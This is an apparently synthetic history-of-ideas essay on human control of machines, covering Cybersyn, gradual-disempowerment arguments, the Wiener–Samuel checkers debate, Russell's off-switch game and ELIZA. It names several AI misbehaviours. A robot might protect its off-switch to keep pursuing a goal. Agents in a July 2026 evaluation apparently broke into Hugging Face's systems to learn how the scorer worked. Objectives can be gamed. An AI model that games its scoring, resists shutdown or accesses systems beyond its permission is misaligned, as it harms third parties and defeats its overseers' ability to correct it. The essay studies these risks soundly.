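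Beer also designed a way for the whole public to respond to the government. Each household could turn a dial from unhappy to happy during a political broadcast, and a meter in the studio would show the total. His son built some prototypes, but the government never installed the system. The dial would have let people react to a minister's proposal but not make their own. It would also have given a less friendly government an easy way to measure discontent, the kind of information Dubarle's machine would need.

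Cybersyn collected figures about production, not about citizens' opinions or private lives, and it never controlled the economy. Medina's research does not support the newspaper reports that a computer was running Chile, or the critics' view that Cybersyn was a tool for totalitarian control. Nor does it support the idea that Cybersyn liberated the workers. Ministers and engineers directed the system, and it was most effective when it carried information to a central command during an emergency.

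In practice Cybersyn centralized direction only slightly, because so little of it worked. Its design could have allowed factories more independence than ordinary state planning, because the software was supposed to leave a factory alone until an agreed time had passed. But officials could have cut that time to zero at any point, and the workers had no power to stop them. An elected government would still have been better placed to direct the system than the officers who overthrew it, but those officers would have gained control of Cybersyn if it had been finished.

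### Losing direction with nobody taking it

Dubarle and Wiener both imagined a person controlling the machines. The English novelist Samuel Butler had suggested in *Erewhon* (1872) that machines might come to rule people without anyone directing them. His traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries earlier, after a scholar argued that they were evolving faster than people. The scholar admits that machines need human help to reproduce, but notes that red clover likewise needs bees. He argues that people already spend their lives feeding and mending machines, and that many would starve if they gave them all up at once. Because each improvement is useful to somebody, people gradually become dependent on machines through a series of sensible decisions.

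Wiener cited Butler to support his own view that the danger lies in what people make of machines. He also warned against taking Butler too seriously, since nobody in 1872 understood how automata behave. But Butler's argument doesn't depend on that, and it differs somewhat from Wiener's. Wiener's remedy was to watch the people who direct the machines. If Butler's scholar is right, this may not help, because each of them may behave reasonably while everyone together loses the ability to change course.

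In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a detailed version of this argument about AI. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these systems have always needed human labour and thought. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without them.

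People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. If AI systems come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff and human checks will lose to those that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, making it harder to keep humans in them. Wages might rise while the machines still needed human help and then collapse before automation was complete, so good wages would not prove that workers were safe.

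Culture has a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it usually dies out when their community fails. If AI systems could create and spread beliefs among themselves, a harmful belief could last even if no human community held it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government can't easily ignore all of them. A soldier, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have less reason to listen to the public. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The evidence about oil is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hold back democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no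 such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison shows that a state's independence from its taxpayers is a danger, but not that losing democracy is the usual result.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that these systems would fail to correct each other. If people lost their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer needed them for revenue. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. People would eventually lose any real power over resources or events, without any AI system having tried to seize it.

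They distinguish two outcomes. Suppose people control 90 per cent of an economy that produces 100 units a year. If it grows to 10,000 units and their share falls to 2 per cent, they have lost influence but are richer, with 200 units instead of 90. The supply of land and energy, however, does not grow like this. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, people's share of land also falls from 90 per cent to 2, and they might struggle to grow food in a very rich economy.

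### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the most direct reply. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income the systems earned for themselves. People with money would still decide which films and books were worth making. On this view, a few owners and officials might gain enormous power over everyone else, but it is hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and companies would lose theirs unless the AI systems had aims of their own. The paper rates a future in which AI systems do as they are told and everyone still loses power as about a tenth as likely as one in which power becomes extremely concentrated, though its tone makes clear that this is a guess.

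If the reply is right, Wiener's original fear was better founded, since a small group would direct the machines. But the reply moves too quickly from owning something to directing it. A small shareholder owns part of an oil company but has no noticeable influence on where it drills. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a related point in an interview with Wilbin, asking how kings who once owned everything had ended up as figureheads. The kings are a doubtful example of gradual loss, because Charles I was beheaded and James II driven out after long open conflicts with Parliament. Duvenaud's other example, the English landowners, is better, because they kept their land and connections while most of the new industrial wealth went to other people.

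Another question in the reply is why a few dozen powerful people would compete so hard that they all lost control, when honest AI advisers could warn them. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors answers that each side in an arms race might have a perfectly loyal AI diplomat and still fail to reach a settlement, because cleverer diplomats may also find cleverer threats, though he admits he is not certain. Much of the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable, which is an open question.

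Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People have often organized against a technology or a government, and Jedlička expects the mere prospect of advanced AI to provoke major conflict. He is surely right that people would resist, but their resistance would be much more effective early on, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. The Chilean truck owners could threaten a government in 1972 because nobody else could move the food. People whose work no one needs could not apply that kind of pressure by striking.

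Voting might seem a safer power, since people don't have to be useful to vote. *How to Count AIs (2026)* responds to the same worry by noting that people could vote to ban AI from critical sectors or to license it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* replies that someone has to enforce such laws. If AI systems enforce them, the laws protect people only as long as those systems care about people or have been built to obey. This reply assumes that people have already handed over enforcement, but voters could refuse to allow this while they still have human police and judges.

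There is little direct evidence so far on whether institutions are losing the ability to change course. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* examined about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of this. But the study concerns individuals, and it describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural, so we can't use the low rate to judge institutions.

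*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* proposes a more useful test: people delegate decisions all the time, and this threatens humanity's future only when they permanently lose the means of revising the arrangement. A city that lets software run its buses has lost little if the council can cancel the contract and other people know how to run a bus service. After twenty years the council may still have the legal power to cancel, but that power will be much harder to use if nobody remembers how to draw up a timetable.

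## A checkers program that beat its author: Wiener against Samuel, 1960

In a 1960 article, Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine even while they were still able to switch it off. His main example was a program that had learned to play checkers better than its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from such programs and replied in the same journal four months later.

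### How the program chose a move

Samuel first ran a checkers program on an IBM computer in 1952, and a version that could learn appeared on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how it worked. Samuel chose checkers because its rules are simple but nobody knew a method that would guarantee a win or a draw. Exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which he estimated would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second.

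The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, counting each side's moves separately, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would pick the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of +9 and −4, and the replies to another lead to +3 and +1. The program would choose the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −4.

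The score was a weighted sum of board features, each measuring the difference between the two sides. The most important was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Others included control of the centre and the number of squares a side could move to.

The program learned in two ways. One was to store positions it had met, along with their scores. If the program had scored a position by looking three moves ahead, and later reached the same position at the end of another three-move search, it could use the stored score and in effect search six moves ahead. It gradually discarded positions it seldom used. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played the opening very well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game.

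The other way was to change the weights. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time, replacing those that seemed to contribute least. It practised by playing against itself, as two players Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

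### One change of weights

Nobody told the program which positions were good. Instead, it compared a position's score with what it found by looking ahead on its next turn. A score based on looking further ahead is usually more reliable, so if the two disagreed, the weights were probably wrong.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the machine scores a position as 32P + 4C + 2M, where P is its advantage in pieces, C its advantage in central squares and M its advantage in squares it can move to. The pieces are equal, and the machine holds two more central squares but has three fewer squares to move to, so the score is 0 + 8 − 6, or 2. After the machine moves and its opponent replies, looking ahead gives a score of 10, which means the first score was 8 too low. Control of the centre should therefore get more weight, because it raised that score, and mobility should get less,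 because it lowered it.

Samuel's program made this correction indirectly. For each feature except the piece advantage, it kept a number r between −1 and 1, which recorded how often the feature had pushed the score in the direction of the later correction. In a feature's early use, each new case moved r a sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the directions agreed, or towards −1 if they did not:

r(new) = r(old) + (±1 − r(old))/16

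If r was 0.20 for the centre, it rises to 0.20 + 0.80/16, or 0.25. If it was 0.16 for mobility, it falls to 0.16 − 1.16/16, or about 0.09. The program then set the weights by powers of two. When one feature's r was at least n times another's but less than n + 1 times, its weight was 2ⁿ times as large. The ratio of the centre's r to mobility's rises from 1.25 to about 2.9, so the centre's weight goes from twice mobility's to four times. If the centre's weight stays at 4, mobility's falls from 2 to 1, and the old position scores 8 − 3, or 5, which is closer to 10 than the original score.

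At first Samuel let the program compare new scores with old ones computed with outdated weights, and the weights swung back and forth. He likened this to the instability that a long delay causes in a feedback loop. Wiener had called the same fault "hunting" when he found it in guns and rudders.

### Eight hours or twenty

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote that checkers machines could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and "indoctrination". Samuel had given a figure of 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Wiener did not explain where his number came from, but it was cautious, since the faster learning Samuel reported supported his argument even better.

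Neither figure means that the program was a master. Samuel wrote that after 28 games in the first series of tests with changing weights, it seemed to be approaching the quality of "a better-than-average player", but its learning was erratic. It had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner, which fits Wiener's remark that such machines were clumsy in the endgame. According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, the program later beat Samuel consistently. But in a sequel to the 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that even a greatly improved version could not outplay checkers masters. Wiener's argument required only that a program could surpass its author.

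### Why an off switch may not be enough

Wiener's article began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. He wanted to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief was dangerous because people inferred from it that they could always interfere with a machine and change its policy.

Wiener began by arguing that a machine can surpass its designer. A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick repeatedly. A program that adjusts its weights may stop losing to it. People who had played against such programs told Wiener that the programs showed originality.

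He then granted that people can probably understand anything a machine does "sooner or later". But the machine works much faster than they do, so they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished, when their criticism would be correct but too late to be useful. Similarly, a driver travelling at 30 metres a second who takes a second and a half to react will hit a wall 40 metres ahead before he touches the brake.

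To prevent a disaster, people need to know that it is coming and have the power to stop it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their limbs are. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener wrote that if the boy had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might drown before he found it.

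People can prevent the harm only if they can notice the problem, understand it and respond in less time than the machine takes to cause the harm. A better off-switch shortens the response. If understanding the problem takes an hour and the harm takes ten minutes, even a perfect switch won't prevent the harm unless people are willing to use it before they understand what is wrong.

In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. They could have shut the system down, but they didn't know what it was doing. Wiener's point about time therefore also applies to programs that,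 like this one, don't learn.

People can decide in advance when a machine should stop. A fuse cuts off the current before anyone understands the fault, and the commission criticized Knight for lacking adequate automatic limits. Such limits work well against many dangers, but only those that somebody has foreseen and found a way to measure.

Wiener added that trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. Science develops over generations, so each scientist sees only a small part of it and can hardly judge whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener therefore rejected what he called the naive assumption that the faster we use new powers, the better.

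### Getting exactly what was asked for

Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to check beforehand that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Otherwise it may pursue only "a colorful imitation" of that purpose. He was asking whether the machine's purpose, in the cybernetic sense, matched an end people had reason to pursue.

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose it makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. After 180 days it has 720,000 unsold bottles, although it has made no error by its own standard. The owner could have told the factory to stop at 50,000 unsold bottles, and it would have stopped after 13 days. But this limit would also keep him from building up stock before a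 busy summer, so he would need an exception, and then perhaps an exception to that. The example shows that a simple measure of success can differ from what the owner wants. It has little to do with speed, since an owner who walked through his warehouse once a week would notice the problem.

Wiener also thought it likely that generals would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to learn from war games, because learning from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. Somebody would have to write the rules for winning those games. Suppose a side gets two points for each enemy base it destroys and loses one for each of its own bases destroyed. A plan that destroys ten enemy bases and loses fifteen scores 20 − 15 = 5 points, which counts as a victory even if every city in the country is in ruins. Wiener warned of a "nominal victory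 on points" that a country might not survive.

These examples are imaginary, but Samuel had already met the same problem in practice. He noted that if he reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away. He also found that a program with a won game could put off winning forever. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to a winning position, so the program had no basis for choosing the move that brought the win closer. He solved this by taking a little off the score for each extra move, and he reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not dealt with the problem properly.

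Samuel's most revealing example, in a footnote, shows how the program could have met its goal without learning checkers. It was designed to make its present scores agree with its later ones, on the theory that perfect agreement would be as good as seeing to the end of the game. But a program could achieve perfect agreement by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and its scores would then not measure who was winning. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to count the piece advantage. He could do so because he spotted the loophole, and because everyone agrees on what it means to win at checkers, whereas few human purposes are as easy to state.

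### Can a servant be both intelligent and obedient?

Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants his slave to be intelligent enough to help him but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suggested that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He wrote that as machines became more capable, the rule of machines that Butler had foreseen in *Erewhon* came nearer. In 1954 he had feared only the people who might use machines.

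Wiener overstated the contradiction between intelligence and obedience. A slave disobeys because he has a life of his own that his master has taken from him. A machine may have no such life, and skill at achieving a goal does not by itself give it a reason to choose a different one, just as making a calculator faster does not make it less obedient.

But a weaker version of the claim is right. People want an intelligent assistant because it can handle situations they have not foreseen, and in those situations it has no exact order to obey. A merchant who tells his agent in a distant port to buy silk at a fair price has to trust the agent's idea of a fair price. He also learns about the market mainly from the agent's letters. If the agent knows much more than the merchant, the merchant may approve whatever the agent proposes, even though the agent never disobeys him.

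*The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021) discusses modern versions of this worry, including the fear that people will delegate so much to machines that they no longer control or understand them. It accepts that automation makes people dependent, as Hegel thought slavery did to masters, but treats this as something we accept in exchange for freedom from our burdens. That may be a fair trade when a machine washes the clothes, since the owner can still tell whether they are clean. The owner loses much more when he can no longer judge the result, because then he has given up direction as well as labour.

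### Samuel's reply

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960 under Wiener's title, with "A Refutation" added. He defended the belief that Wiener had attacked. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic, has no will and, except when it malfunctions, produces nothing that people have not put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* gives a wording of this last claim in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name.

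Samuel argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. When the checkers program gives up one piece to capture two, it derives that move from the goal of winning, which Samuel gave it. He wrote that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

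Samuel held this view for the rest of his career. In 1962, in *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He told Burck that even if programs learned to modify their own rules or design better machines, somebody would first have to show them how. People would need to understand more to do this, and their control would grow with their understanding. He allowed one theoretical exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

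In a draft of his 1981 comments on Wiener's 1952 paper, Samuel described Wiener's later attitude as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He regretted that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". But twenty years without the harm Wiener feared are weak evidence that he was wrong, because the danger he described grows with a machine's speed and ability to learn, and few computers in 1981 were learning anything that mattered. Samuel admitted in another draft that recent advances in computing would have greatly increased Wiener's worries.

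Samuel much preferred the 1952 paper, in which Wiener had written that the threat from machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will. In 1981, Samuel thought this was still true. But the bottle factory fits that description exactly, since its owner made a mistake and the machine carried it out for six months. Wiener's main argument never required a machine to have a will, though he partly invited that misunderstanding by writing about slaves and the rule of machines.

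### Does writing a program mean foreseeing what it will do?

Samuel was right that a program does only what its instructions and data lead it to do, so we know where to look when something goes wrong. If a bank's software refuses loans to everyone in one district, it is more helpful to ask who chose the data and the measure of success than to talk of the machine's prejudice. In one draft Samuel reasonably complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

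But an author may be unable to predict what his program will do, even though everything that comes out of it was in some sense put in. A student could write a ten-line program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The student would understand every line, but nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the question since 1742.

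Samuel's own experiments support the same point. He gave his program a list of features without specifying how much each should count, or whether to count it for or against a position. Samuel reported that at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point in the first 28 games. Two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. Although he wrote the rules that produced these changes, he had to look at the results to find out what they were.

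His claim that control grows with understanding has a similar weakness, because people can improve a machine without first understanding why the improvement works. Samuel had discovered some of the program's features "more or less by accident", and they had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore. He had also failed to program some ideas that experts seemed to use, because he could not define them.

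Samuel told Burck that the program beat him through speed and accuracy, not through any knowledge he could not have. He said it made an analysis in a few seconds that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to be reassuring, but a man who needs years to check an analysis cannot check it during the game, which was what worried Wiener.

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were much more optimistic than Samuel about what machines would achieve, also rejected the idea that a programmer can accurately predict what his program will do, in a passage that Creative Computing (1977) reprinted. They disagreed with Samuel about people, and accepted one of the two conclusions that he had thought too absurd to believe. According to Burck, they held that a human being is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes and experience program us too.

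Wiener had the better argument on this question. Samuel showed that we don't need to attribute a will to a machine to explain what it does, but the danger Wiener described can arise without one. Whether a program's author is responsible for behavior he could not foresee is a separate question, which becomes urgent when the machine is a weapon.

### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made Wiener's warning about purposes central to his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that researchers have mostly built machines on what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The better a machine is at pursuing its objective, the more damage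 a mistake in the objective can do.

Russell also explains why a machine might resist being switched off, whereas Wiener had explained only why people might try too late. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off. A capable enough robot could therefore work out that it should protect its switch, without any fear of death or desire for power. Samuel dismissed this danger, but his account of where a machine's intentions come from helps to explain it, because the robot would be forming a subsidiary intention, in his sense, from a goal its programmer chose.

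Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel set out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is deciding whether to run the bottle factory over a holiday. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner would want this, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would not, which would be worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 4, or 2. If it lets her decide, and she always knows what she wants, she will either let it run, for +10, or switch it off, for 0. The expected value is then 6, so the machine does better by letting her decide.

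But this depends on the owner's judgment. If she chooses correctly with probability q, letting her decide is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. At q = 0.9 this is 5, which is still better than going ahead. At q = 0.5, no better than a coin toss, it is only 1, and a machine designed to help her would do better to ignore her. Wiener gave a reason to expect q to fall, since a person who cannot follow what a fast machine is doing is close to guessing. Russell's proposal therefore reduces Wiener's problem about purposes but does not remove his problem about time.

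Ryan Carey raised another difficulty in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). Programmers must supply the assumptions a machine uses to infer what people want from their behaviour. Carey showed that if those assumptions are wrong, the machine may become confident of the wrong answer and lose its reason to accept being switched off. Programmers would no longer need to write down the whole purpose correctly, but they would still have to get these assumptions right in advance.

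An incident in July 2026 tested both Wiener's and Samuel's positions. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, an independent organization that studies AI systems, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Samuel could fairly say that the agents didn't need a will to do this. People had set a task with a score, and the attack on Hugging Face looks like a subsidiary intention that the agents derived from it. But nobody at OpenAI had specified the steps in between. Modern systems of this kind also grow out of an approach that Samuel set aside in 1959 as less efficient, in which rewards and punishments train a network that starts with random connections. His assurance that a machine follows "rules specified by the programmer"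 is much less informative about such a network than about a checkers program with sixteen named features.

The incident supports Wiener's point about purposes, since a high score was only an imitation of the skill the evaluation was meant to measure. It also supports his point about time, since OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. The company could have stopped the agents at any time, but for that week it was like Wiener's patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who does not know where his limbs are.

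## ELIZA and Weizenbaum's case that some decisions belong to people

In 1960 Wiener had feared that people would understand a fast machine too late to correct it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he described people who would rather not understand it, whom he called gadget worshipers. They are impatient with human unreliability and like subordinates who never answer back, so a machine delights them. Wiener suspected that they also want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on their superiors, or on a device that seems objective but that they cannot fully understand. He admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case.

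Wiener expected the official who started an atomic war to ease his conscience by placing the responsibility elsewhere. Shipwrecked sailors do this when they draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat. An officer helps a firing squad do it by putting blank cartridges in some of the rifles, so that each man can hope he killed nobody. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, did it when he told his judges he had obeyed orders.

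The sailors' case is somewhat different, because drawing lots may be the fairest method when nobody has a better claim to live, and they agree to it openly. People evade responsibility when they adopt a method and then speak as though nobody had chosen it. A hospital manager who closes a ward because a computer program recommended it has chosen to use the program and to follow its advice. She is responsible for both choices, even if she could not have done the calculation herself.

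Wiener made the same complaint three weeks before he died, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964). He said the danger from computers was essentially "intellectual laziness", and that people who left decisions to a machine might be cowardly as well as lazy. He thought people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, but gave no evidence for the figure. He wanted a machine that would show a government what would happen if it launched its missiles under many different circumstances, rather than one that would tell it when to launch them.

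Wiener's rule for dividing work was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to give the computer what was the computer's. Computers were faster and more uniform, but the brain could work with ideas that nobody had yet defined clearly, as it does in writing a poem. Wiener wanted a human critic in the system wherever success depended on a human standard that nobody could reduce to rules. A translating machine could offer several versions of a sentence, and a translator would choose the one that fitted the sense. A medical machine could pick out facts for a doctor, but he warned that a machine that completed the diagnosis alone would probably cause many deaths.

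This rule depends on what machines can do. Wiener limited his remark about vague ideas to the computers of his day, and he allowed that a translating machine might eventually learn enough from its human teacher to work almost alone. As computers improve, the rule leaves fewer things to people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted a limit that would not change with the technology.

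### How ELIZA made conversation

In January 1966 Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA, a program that conversed with people through an electric typewriter. He named the program after Eliza Doolittle in Shaw's *Pygmalion*, because people could teach it to speak better. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their own words back to them.

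Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, explained that he picked the psychiatric interview because the therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes an example he gave later. If a psychiatrist says "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco", the patient assumes that he wants to hear what the patient will say, not that he is ignorant.

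Suppose a user types "My landlord never listens to me." ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one, here "my". It also swaps the pronouns, which gives "your landlord never listens to you", and then tries the patterns listed under that keyword. One pattern matches any words, then "your", then any further words. ELIZA puts the words after "your" into a template beginning "Why do you say your", and prints "Why do you say your landlord never listens to you?" The next time the same pattern matches, ELIZA uses the next template on its list, so it seldom repeats itself.

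If the user then types "It rained all week", ELIZA finds no keyword. It may print a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or a reply built from an earlier statement it stored, such as "Earlier you said your landlord never listens to you." The program has no information about landlords, even though the second reply looks like the remark of an attentive listener. It could answer "My landlord died this morning" with "Why do you say your landlord died this morning?" The word "computer" has an especially high rank, so a user who complains that the landlord broke her computer might get the reply "Do computers worry you?"

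### The secretary and the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that he wanted readers to re-evaluate the program once they saw how it worked, but many of its users did not do so. His secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed recording everyone's conversations with the program to study them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes, some people also believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Researchers now use the name "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding it lacks.

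These anecdotes are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Weizenbaum did not count how many users reacted this way or question them systematically. His secretary may have wanted to be alone at the typewriter as people do when they write in a diary, without believing that the program understood her.

The psychiatrists worried Weizenbaum more. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues described a similar program and suggested that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, which would help hospitals short of therapists. Weizenbaum thought a psychiatrist who believed this must see himself as an information processor following rules, and no longer as a human being trying to heal another.

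Weizenbaum had a personal reason to speak out when colleagues did not. His Jewish family fled Berlin in 1936, when he was thirteen. *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him, and he could not sit by and watch MIT behave the same way. The comparison is unfair to MIT, but it helps explain the anger in his book.

### Deciding and choosing

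The reaction to ELIZA moved Weizenbaum to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985). Readers often summarize the book's argument as a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding means working out which option a rule requires, and a computer can do that. Choosing takes judgment, which people acquire by living a human life.

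Suppose a housing charity scores applicants from 0 to 10 for need and from 0 to 10 for time on the list. A man scores 8 and 3, and a woman scores 5 and 7. A computer can add the scores and decide that the woman gets the flat, by 12 points to 11. Someone still has to choose whether need should count for more than waiting, or whether to set the scores aside because the man's wife has just died.

A programmer could answer that the charity should add points for bereavement. Weizenbaum did not deny that a computer could follow such a rule, or even devise a better one. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be "alien" in some human affairs, because it would learn about the world through a very different history from ours, without a childhood or a family.

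Weizenbaum included judging and psychotherapy among the affairs that should be left to people. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct, but that computers would make them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also opposed any project that would replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" with a computer, and any whose side effects were irreversible and not entirely foreseeable.

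In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan objected that ruling out research with unforeseeable side effects would exclude almost any interesting work on energy, transport or communication. Buchanan, who worked at Stanford on programs that could explain their reasoning, was also troubled that Weizenbaum seemed to think some moral refusals needed no explanation. He asked how the public or its representatives could make an informed decision about scientists' work if the scientists would not give reasons for stopping it.

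### Reasoning only about means

Weizenbaum thought psychiatrists could take ELIZA seriously because they were already in the habit of instrumental reason, his term for reasoning about how to achieve a goal without asking whether it is worth achieving. This resembles what Wiener called know-how without know-what, but Weizenbaum also tried to explain how know-how displaces know-what.

Weizenbaum argued that the success of science has persuaded people that being rational is the same as being logical. They therefore assume that when two groups disagree, one is misinformed or the two have failed to communicate, and that an expert can fix this with better information. They overlook the possibility that the groups want incompatible things. The blog post *the consequences of materialist* (2021) reprints the passage, in which Weizenbaum concludes that this way of thinking ends by denying that human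 values exist. For example, a council that wants to build a road through a cemetery may think mourners object because the traffic figures were poorly explained, when the mourners may understand the figures and still object. Stout (1996) quotes Weizenbaum's complaint that people can count but are forgetting how to say what is worth counting.

Weizenbaum's most disturbing example came from the Vietnam War. According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they offered the military a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Because they withheld their real reason, nobody in the government had to answer it. A defender could say that a protest would have achieved nothing and that mines might have killed fewer people.

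John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Weizenbaum was wrong to blame rationality when someone puts bad assumptions into a program and gets bad answers. McCarthy wanted to criticize the assumptions instead. He had a good point, because a council that gives the mourners' wishes no weight has made a bad assumption, and writing the weight down would at least let the mourners see it and object. But Weizenbaum was right that the weight is still a choice, as it was with Dubarle's governing machine.

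### McCarthy's review

McCarthy reviewed the whole book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". In a March draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, so readers could hardly tell what he believed. When the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) reread the book almost half a century later, he also found it sweeping and contradictory.

McCarthy's main argument concerned therapy. He agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do, but he thought psychotherapy was worth doing and saw no reason to forbid a program that could cure people. He compared Weizenbaum's objection to the old religious objections to dissecting corpses. The popes eventually accepted that a doctor could treat the body as a machine for medical purposes and still regard it as the temple of the soul. McCarthy argued that a psychiatrist could similarly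 study the mind as a mechanism without losing respect for his patient.

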